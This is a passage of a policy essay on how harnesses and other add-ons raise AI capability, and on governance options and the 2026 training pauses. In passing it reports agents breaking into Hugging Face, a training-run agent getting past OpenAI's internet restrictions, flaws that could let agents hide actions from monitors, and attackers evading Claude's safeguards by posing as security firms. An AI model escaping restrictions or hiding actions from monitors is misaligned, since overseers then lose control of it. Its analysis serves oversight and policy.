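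Goemans and colleagues propose better testing and forecasting of models, along with four kinds of governance that go beyond the model. Each depends on somebody having the right information:

| Proposal | Who would do the work | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Test what a given attacker could achieve | Model developers and outside evaluators | Attackers' likely money, skill and time, and the best current harnesses |
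| Watch code sites and leaderboards | Model developers | The new harness's code, the model it used and records of its runs |
| Forecast gains | Researchers and model developers | Scores with and without add-ons, for many models |
| System governance | Companies that sell unusually capable systems | What the model's developer tested, and how the whole system performs |
| Entity governance | Managers and safety staff, sometimes with a regulator | Which of the organisation's projects could unlock a new ability |
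| Agent governance | Agent developers and the services that agents use | Which agent is acting, and for whom |
| Cloud governance | Companies that rent out computers | Who the customer is, how much computing they use and sometimes what they run |

An evaluator can't find the most a model could ever do, because nobody can try every harness. The paper therefore suggests asking only what somebody with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. For the volunteer in Lisbon, the resources might be $5,000 and two months. The answer still depends on how skilled the evaluator assumes the volunteer is. METR's team gained little from its work on a GPT-4 agent, while Land, working alone, beat every laboratory's model on ARC-AGI-2. A developer who planned for an average hobbyist would have underestimated what Land could do.

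Testing before release also cannot cover a harness that somebody writes a year later, so the paper recommends that developers keep monitoring after release. They would follow leaderboards such as SWE-bench and Cybench, along with GitHub, Reddit and X, and retest models already in use when a promising technique appears. They would also exchange information about attackers. This proposal deals most directly with the spread of add-ons. It also takes little effort to start. Nobody could test every public tool that the UK AI Security Institute counted, but developers can use leaderboards to find the few harnesses that reach the top of a benchmark.

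Developers could use forecasts to decide how much safety margin to leave for add-ons that don't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues expect forecasting to work better for extra computation, where researchers have begun to find regular patterns, than for harnesses. Results so far support them. Changing the harness has improved performance hardly at all on some tests and a great deal on others, which is too wide a range for setting a sensible margin.

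Under system governance, the provider of a system much more capable than its base model would be asked to test the whole system and add safeguards. The model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests covered. This approach suits the Singapore firm, which has customers and could afford some testing. Goemans and colleagues concede that it is hard to pick out the few providers that matter from so many.

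Under entity governance, a regulator or the organisation itself would examine the organisation's decision-making as a whole. A company might, for example, require a safety review before staff publish a harness that unlocks a new ability. This could have caught a risky release from a large laboratory, but has little effect on independent developers, as the paper also says.

Agent governance includes giving agents unique identifiers, limiting what they can access and setting rules for how they communicate. A bank could use the identifiers to refuse requests from agents it didn't recognise. But an attacker has no reason to identify their agent honestly, so identifiers work only where services can tell agents from people and reject agents without a valid identifier.

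Cloud companies could check customers' identities, scan some of their activity for misuse or look for unusual amounts of computing. Searching code for flaws can take a lot of computation, so a sudden jump in use might be a sign of it, though Goemans and colleagues doubt the jump would always stand out. They think these methods are most promising together. For example, a company might open a customer's logs only if a classifier had flagged the content, computing use had jumped and the customer had no known legitimate reason for the jump.

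### A new harness on Monday

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a general-purpose harness as the top-scoring open-source agent on CyberGym, a public test in which agents find a flaw in a program and prove it exists by triggering it. Its developers attribute the score to the agent's design rather than to special guidance on hacking, so someone searching GitHub only for hacking tools might have missed it.

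The benchmark's organisers and the teams that lost first place would probably notice on Monday. The model's developer would notice if it had assigned someone to check leaderboards. The next step is to find out whether the score is real, since an agent with internet access might look up a known answer. NVIDIA's team reports that network access affects scores and that it checked its own runs for cheating.

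On Tuesday, evaluators attach the harness to other models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a test pipeline that makes this fairly easy. The evaluator can keep the same tests and only has to prepare the new harness's software and write a small connector that starts it and gives it the task.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which compares combinations of models and harnesses, gives an idea of the cost. It has 920 tasks and allows $10 and 90 minutes for each. If every attempt used its whole budget, testing one harness would cost $9,200 with one model and $92,000 with ten. A large developer or government institute can afford that, at least for the few harnesses that look important.

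The evaluators should also try the new harness alongside older ones, because an attacker can easily run two harnesses and keep whichever answer works. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) ran several harnesses with the same model on 33 hacking challenges. No single harness was best, and a combination solved the most challenges. The researchers were promoting their own system for combining harnesses, so the result needs independent confirmation.

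Each developer can retest its own models, including versions without safeguards, which outsiders may not be able to use. A government institute is better placed to compare models from several companies, including open-weight ones. If the harness makes an older model dangerous, the evaluator has to warn other developers and the people who defend likely targets.

Governments have some practice working together on this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a joint exercise on testing agents, the third of its kind, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. But the exercise was meant to improve testing methods. A warning on Wednesday would also require a contact at each company and an agreement on what evaluators may share, since a public announcement could lead attackers to the harness.

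By Thursday, a hosted model's provider could adjust its classifiers to recognise the harness's typical requests, or limit advanced cyber work to verified customers. Users might evade the classifiers by rewriting the prompts. GitHub could take down the code, but not the copies people already had.

All this assumes a public harness and a hosted model. The other combinations are harder:

| Harness | Model | Who might notice | Who could restrict its use |
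|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hosted | Anyone watching the leaderboard | The model's provider |
| Private | Hosted | The provider, from patterns of use | The provider |
| Public | Open-weight | Anyone watching the leaderboard | A cloud company, if the user rents computers from it |
| Private | Open-weight | A cloud company, or the target of an attack | A cloud company, if the user rents computers from it |

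The GTG-1002 group combined a private harness with a hosted model, and Anthropic could close the group's accounts. But a provider in that position may not have the harness's code, so it may be unable to give it to other companies for testing.

With a public harness and an open-weight model, retesting still helps defenders learn what they are about to face. If the harness is also private and the attacker owns the computers, there is no result to notice, nothing to retest and no account to close. Goemans and colleagues recommend preparing for such cases by making society more resilient. In biology, for example, US policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. This screening can stop a dangerous project whichever model and harness helped to plan it. For hacking, the nearest equivalent is fixing flaws before someone exploits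 them.

### What developers disclose about thirty agents

System governance depends on tests of the whole agent, but few companies publish any. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched documents, websites and demonstrations for public information on 30 agents, but did not test the agents themselves.

They used language models to help find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria. An agent had to be able to work largely on its own, pursue a complex goal, change something outside the conversation and handle a range of tasks. It also had to meet at least one of several measures of importance, such as having 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without software engineering skills. The final 30 were 12 chat applications, such as Claude Code and Manus,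 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work.

The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each of the 30 agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. They found documented third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of these had developers who disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

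The other companies may have done testing but kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 supplied substantive comments. Some makers may also assume that the base model's tests are enough, although Staufer said in an interview reported by Free Malaysia Today that behaviour critical to safety also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

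Responsibility is hard to assign because several companies contribute to one product. HubSpot's agents, for example, use OpenAI's models, HubSpot's harness and instructions from the business that sets them up. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its agents will be used, and the business can't inspect the model. But almost all of the 30 agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators can learn a lot by testing a few models with good harnesses, and three providers could act quickly against a dangerous use of most of these products.

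The Index also shows large gaps in agent governance. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that a site could verify where they came from. Six of the agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

The Monday harness would probably not qualify for the Index, which excludes specialised agents and frameworks that need a programmer. The cut-off date was 31 December 2025, so the Index missed OpenClaw's rapid growth in the following weeks. A yearly survey can put pressure on large companies to disclose more, but it is too slow and too selective to detect a new add-on.

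### Finding agents on an organisation's own machines

A company may not know which agents run on its own laptops. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) introduces Agent Detector, a free Windows program designed to find agents that employees use without approval.

The researchers want to find unapproved programs early because agents can create scripts and other agents. Suppose an organisation removes a share *δ* of its unapproved programs each month. A fraction *φ* of the programs can create new ones, and each of these creates *σ* a month. If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, the total grows exponentially. In the researchers' illustration, *σφ* is 10%. With *δ* at 5%, the total grows by at least 5% a month, but with *δ* at 15% it levels off at ten programs per employee. Nobody has measured *σ*, so it isn't known whether *σφ* exceeds *δ* at any real company.

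Finding the agents is difficult because they behave like other software. Both an agent and a program that installs updates connect to a remote service and run commands. Canale and Soulis show this with "behavioural twins", pairs of programs that do the same things except that only one contacts an AI service. A detector that uses only behaviour can't tell the two apart.

Agent Detector also tries to identify the service. It checks connections against known AI addresses and looks at settings, installed software and traces of past use. The researchers compared it with two rules based on behaviour, using 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless tasks, three of which were twins of agents. They ran everything five times on one laptop and counted a detection if it occurred in most of the runs:

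| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless tasks flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule for common programming environments | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Canale and Soulis explain that the perfect score overstates Agent Detector's performance. They had corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases, and it found two agents in only three of the five runs. They also ran the scans within seconds of each agent starting, whereas in normal use Agent Detector scans once an hour. It can recognise some AI services only while Windows stores the address lookup, which it did for no more than five minutes in the tests. When the researchers scanned an agent that connected only occasionally, 15 of 40 scans found it.

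The program missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux environment on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar web address. It did find an agent using a simulated local model, which matters because a real open-weight model on a laptop may send nothing to an outside company. The researchers designed the program for employees who aren't hiding anything, and it seems useful for that. A spy or a determined employee could evade it, and people outside the organisation can't use it to see what is running there.

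### Two objections and the paper's replies

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and other famous systems used models at or near the frontier, so governing the best models may be the most effective way to prevent harm. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things with them, even if the best results require a frontier model. They also say they want to add to model governance, not replace it.

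The reply is fair, but much of the objection still holds. A harness needs a competent model, and better training often makes other gains possible. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that OpenAI's o1 far outperformed GPT-4o on two difficult tests after a small amount of extra training in reasoning. Such training also increased the benefit of spending more computation on each answer. Model developers therefore still have a great deal of control over what add-ons can achieve, until they release the weights.

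The other objection is that the alternatives are premature or can't work. System governance would involve too many companies, entity governance could turn into box-ticking, and cloud monitoring faces legal and technical obstacles. Trying everything at once could also waste limited staff and money. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of the ideas may fail, but argue that governments should start preparing now, because if they wait until model governance has clearly failed, they will have nothing ready.

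That is a good argument for research and trials, but a weaker one for new legal duties. Monitoring leaderboards could begin immediately with a few people and a testing budget. Cloud monitoring needs much more evidence before it becomes compulsory, because the paper doesn't show that it could reliably identify an attacker.

### Privacy, cost and volunteer authors

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in 2024 to a US proposal for identity checks on cloud customers. Goemans and colleagues cite it as arguing that such checks conflict with other rules, including privacy rules. Reading what customers run would be even more intrusive, because a hospital might use the same service to analyse patients' records, and a law firm to review a client's documents. Goemans and colleagues hope that encryption and related techniques will limit what a cloud company sees,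 but question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

Monitoring inside a company raises similar problems, even if the software doesn't read anyone's messages. Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to record the names of tools, but they point out that hourly records can show when a particular employee was working with an agent. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing this kind of monitoring. When Agent Detector finds an agent, it tells the user but doesn't block the agent, which seems a sensible compromise for people acting in good faith.

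Goemans and colleagues warn that requiring AI companies to obtain a licence may protect established firms from new competitors, who would find the legal work harder to afford. Google is one of those established firms, so its researchers are acknowledging a problem that could benefit their employer. Google could also benefit if some responsibility moved from model developers to the companies that build on their models, although the paper asks developers to do more as well.

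Volunteers could afford even less. The paper says it may be neither feasible nor useful to impose frontier safety practices on ordinary systems. But a harness at the top of a cyber leaderboard isn't ordinary, and the paper doesn't specify what an unpaid author would have to do. If unpaid authors had to produce an expensive safety report, some would stop entering public benchmarks, and evaluators would lose results they rely on.

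It would make more sense for model developers and public institutes to pay for the retesting. A leaderboard could ask entrants for their code and run records, and wait a week or two before publishing the most worrying entries, much as security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before describing it. The volunteer would then have to send in some files and wait. She could still publish the harness elsewhere, so the delay would depend on her cooperation.

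## The pauses of 2026 and whether add-ons would carry progress on

Asking a volunteer to wait two weeks before publishing a harness is a small request. OpenAI gave up far more in the summer of 2026, when it stopped part of its own training for two weeks. By December, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for rules that would slow the whole industry. Such measures delay better base models, but people can still use add-ons to improve what existing models do. The value of a pause therefore depends partly on how much progress add-ons could bring during it.

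### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided task by task what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI described both steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold then, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

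The September pause covered much more. An agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a trained model with tools) for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It seems to have announced this only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether the pause was still on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier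 in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. The company expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

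Stopping tool-using inference probably held up OpenAI's own work on harnesses, because engineers can't test a harness without running the model in it. A pause limited to training wouldn't have had that effect. But OpenAI must have made exceptions or used less capable models, because before training resumed it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments.

### Who could carry on

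Neither pause applied to anyone outside OpenAI. Anthropic and Google could still train and release models, and people who had downloaded open-weight models could still run them. The word "internal" in OpenAI's announcement suggests that its customers kept their access, so a developer could have spent the 11 days improving a harness around one of OpenAI's released models. The experiment in which GPT-5.4 improved its own harness took about 32 hours, so there was time for eight such runs in a row, though the later runs would probably have improved the harness less.

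Anthropic's delay is longer, at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the main training of its next model would begin in January 2027 instead of November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to the need for better safeguards, not to any incident. Smaller-scale research continued, and he expected it to make up some of the lost time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is moving over 100 more. Meanwhile, its customers can keep building add-ons for its existing models.

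### What the proposals would hold back

Most proposals for slowing AI also focus on a few companies' models. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, called on governments to pace frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced AI. That would not cover a volunteer's public harness unless a government counted it as frontier development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.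 Sam Altman also wrote that pacing is not stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026).

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law Amodei outlines in the sequel would apply only to frontier companies. The volunteer would again have no duties, but the law could still affect add-ons indirectly. One provision would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next generation, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study the new model.

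The rule, as Diario TI describes it, might still let the new model spend those weeks writing harnesses for itself or for weaker models, because a better harness isn't a next-generation model. The company could then end the wait with research agents that were much better at building the next model, without any retraining. Legislators would have to decide whether the rule should cover that work.

Another provision would let an agency block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't propose specific levels. The agency could account for add-ons without regulating their authors if it tested each model with the best harness it could find. If a new harness took a model past the limit, the agency could act against a hosted model or a planned release, but not against an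 open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is less sure that slowing down would be worth it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to prepare by defining thresholds at which automated AI research would become severely risky. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

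One of their criteria is that a policy should slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. Most public harnesses would therefore be welcome, and some of the people taken off risky research might build more of them. This is sensible for a harness that processes invoices, but the same policy would also speed up the spread of the few harnesses that make hacking easier, unless somebody tested for them.

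OpenAI's proposals concern the base model most directly. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not specify a first limit or a starting date. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI should surpass people, and said developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved. They want the first limit to prioritise whether people can monitor a model, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

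The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers for better predictions. Suppose that at each of *N* places in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Its perplexity is then

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for its latest models. These figures are below 1, so they are presumably on a related scale.

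A harness doesn't change the base model's weights, so a better harness doesn't change the model's perplexity on a fixed text. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 nevertheless depends heavily on the harness. Under30CEO points out that reasoning techniques can also raise ability without changing perplexity. Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well, and these would have to include tests of complete agents for the limits to account for add-ons at all.

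A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as a book, goes much further. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and track AI chips to check compliance. The coalition would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or that made the limits harder to verify. People could keep using safe existing applications.

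Of these proposals, only this one might directly forbid someone from writing a harness. It would surely allow a tool that counts kettles, but a harness that lets agents design and run AI experiments would be a more likely target, because it could speed up the research that the agreement is meant to stop. But inspectors can count the chips in a data centre much more easily than they can discover that someone at home has written a few hundred lines of Python.

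### How many years of growth an add-on could replace

Suppose a worldwide pause stops training runs from getting larger, and the compute used in the largest runs would otherwise have grown fivefold each year. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. A gain of *G* replaces *t* years of growth if 5^*t* = *G*, so *t* = ln *G* / ln 5. A gain of 5 therefore replaces one year of growth, and a gain of 20 replaces about 1.9 years.

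This leaves out better training methods, which let developers get more from the same compute. If these were worth another threefold improvement each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a pause that stopped both would hold back growth of 15 times a year. The same add-ons would then replace less of it:

| Gain from the add-on | Years replaced, if growth is 5 times a year | Years replaced, if growth is 15 times a year |
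|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

A real pause might not stop work on training methods, since both OpenAI and Anthropic kept smaller-scale research going. In that case, some of the improvement would continue even without add-ons.

The table isn't a forecast for AI in general. Its estimates of gains date from 2023 and vary greatly between tasks. Developers have since built some of the techniques into their models, so they couldn't benefit from them again during a pause that began now. Two fivefold gains may also combine to much less than a 25-fold gain. Each add-on helps only once, so developers would need a steady supply of new ones to replace the growth prevented by a long pause.

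Making up for the pauses that actually happened takes much less. At fivefold growth a year, six weeks of progress is a factor of 5^(6/52), or about 1.2, and 11 days is about 1.05. Many add-ons provide larger gains than that on the tasks they were built for. Amodei, however, hopes that slowing down could give us an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. To cancel that out, add-ons would need to provide a 5- to 25-fold gain on the abilities that make those models dangerous.

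Even then, the comparison makes add-ons look more damaging to a pause than they are, because developers would have built many of them anyway. Suppose that over one year, add-ons improve performance on some task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Without a pause, training compute also grows fivefold, so the combined improvement is equivalent to a 25-fold increase, if the gains multiply. With a pause, AI still improves by the equivalent of a fivefold increase, but it misses a full year of growth in training compute.

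Add-ons undermine a pause only to the extent that it leads people to build more of them, which will probably happen to some degree. Under30CEO already advises founders to invest in data and workflows in case model progress slows, and a company whose engineers can't train a larger model may have them improve its harness instead. But to make up the whole year in the example, this extra work would have to raise the add-ons' contribution from 5 to 25. A company can also give its staff other work, as Anthropic has done by moving people to safety.

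### Whether a pause stores up capability

Opponents of a pause can make another argument, which holds even if add-ons don't keep up with training. People rarely discover everything a model can do in its first few months. During a long pause, they would keep inventing better harnesses and skills, and companies might keep buying chips. When training resumed, companies would build a much larger model, and developers would immediately run it in harnesses improved over years.

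Suppose again that training compute would have grown fivefold in each of two years. A company that pauses for the first year but keeps buying chips may be able to train with 25 times the original compute in the second. It would then have caught up to where it would have been without the pause, but without building the intermediate model, which might have shown people what could go wrong. The jump in capability would be even larger if the new model could use add-ons that older models were too weak to use well.

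This is a serious objection to a pause that ends without conditions. The objection is weaker if the rules also limit how quickly training can grow afterwards. Under OpenAI's proposal, for instance, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold, so they couldn't go straight from the smallest model to the largest.

The underlying model also limits what add-ons can achieve, as Auto-GPT's users found in 2023. During a pause, developers would probably find the easiest improvements first and then make slower progress. Nobody knows where the limit lies for today's models, but it is probably much higher than it was for GPT-4, since newer models can follow longer and more complicated procedures.

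The extra capability also becomes available gradually. If somebody publishes a harness that makes an existing model much better at hacking, defenders learn about the danger before the next model arrives, and the provider of a hosted model can restrict that use. Less of the existing model's ability then remains undiscovered when training resumes. The worst case is an add-on that helps current models little but stronger ones much more, because tests during the pause wouldn't reveal the danger.

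A pause also gives defenders time. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents tested the company's security and found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used it to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw. Users still have to install the update, but existing models with add-ons can help make software safer while newer models are paused.

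Amodei thinks such time is worth more now than it would have been in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents and so couldn't deceive or cheat much. Today's models do enough for researchers to learn what goes wrong and try to correct it. Better harnesses should help, because a model that works on a task for hours can reveal problems that never appear in a short conversation.

The argument about stored-up capability is therefore a good reason to lift a pause gradually and to keep testing existing models with new add-ons during the pause. It is a weaker reason to reject a pause altogether, because even if every add-on works as well as its author hopes, defenders have longer to prepare when the base model isn't improving too.

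### Pausing training only

None of these proposals is law. Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though Democratic gains in the midterm elections may lead Congress to press for stricter rules. A government that wanted a pause would have to decide whether to restrict only training or also access to models and the publication of add-ons.

Training is the easiest to police, because the largest runs need huge data centres that few companies can afford. Outsiders still need a way to check that a run has stopped, and OpenAI's late announcement in October shows how little they can learn from a company's own statements. Independent evaluators working inside the company could confirm it. They would also have to watch smaller runs, since a company might otherwise make progress through many projects that each stayed below the limit.

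A high limit would barely affect universities and volunteers, because they can't afford runs of that size anyway, and they could keep publishing harnesses. But the limit would have to cover the developers of open-weight models too. The best open-weight models were recently about four months behind the leaders overall, so if only the companies with hosted models stopped, open-weight developers might catch up before a six-month pause ended. Covering them would leave independent researchers with no new leading models to download and study.

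### Restricting access as well

A government could also require companies to limit who can use their strongest hosted models. Approved customers might keep full access while everyone else used a weaker model or had no access to tools for advanced hacking. The volunteer in Lisbon could still publish her harness, but most people would get less out of it. The restriction would also slow work on new harnesses, because stronger models tend to write better ones.

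Providers could enforce this without finding add-on authors, but they would find it hard to decide which customers to trust. The GTG-1002 group got round Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms, and similar groups might use a front company or a stolen account. Harnesses that a strong model had written before the restriction, like those GPT-5.5 wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, would also keep working with weaker models.

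This design would hinder open research more than a training pause would. Under a strict approval system, an independent researcher such as Land might not have qualified to use the three companies' models in his solver, and the public would then have known less about what those models could do together. Hugging Face had trouble getting a strong enough model while under attack, so defenders would need approval in hours rather than weeks. Letting companies alone choose which researchers may study their models would also be unwise, because they might turn down their critics.

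### Restricting publication

A government could instead forbid publishing add-ons that give a model a dangerous ability. This would target the spread of harnesses directly, but it is the hardest of the three designs to enforce. Developers may be anonymous or live abroad. Nobody can recall copies once they have spread, so the authorities would have to act before publication, when they may not know the add-on exists.

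They would also have to decide what counts as dangerous. A ban on add-ons made specifically for attacks would miss NVIDIA's general-purpose harness, which did very well on a hacking test, but a broader ban that covered it would deprive programmers of a useful tool. An effective ban would also have to cover some research papers and essays as well as code, because other developers could rebuild a good harness from a clear description.

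The harm to open research would be correspondingly great. Safety evaluators use public harnesses to find out what models can do, and defenders use many of the same tools as attackers. Volunteers might stop publishing harmless work if they couldn't tell in advance whether it was legal. Large companies could continue to build powerful harnesses in private, so outsiders would fall further behind them.

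A narrower rule might be worth trying. It could delay an add-on's publication only if tests showed that it let a widely available model do something seriously harmful, such as break into a realistic simulated network that the same model had failed to break into without the add-on. A public institute would pay for the tests, and the delay would expire after a few months unless the institute could justify extending it. Defenders could use that time to fix the flaws that the add-on exploited. A determined author could ignore the rule, but many people who build add-ons for research would probably cooperate.

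The best choice depends on which models a dangerous harness needs. If it works only with the strongest hosted models, restricting access to them gives most of the protection, and people can still publish harnesses freely. If it works with an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, restricting hosted models achieves very little. Delaying publication might then give a hospital a few weeks to fix its systems, provided nobody else has come up with the same harness.
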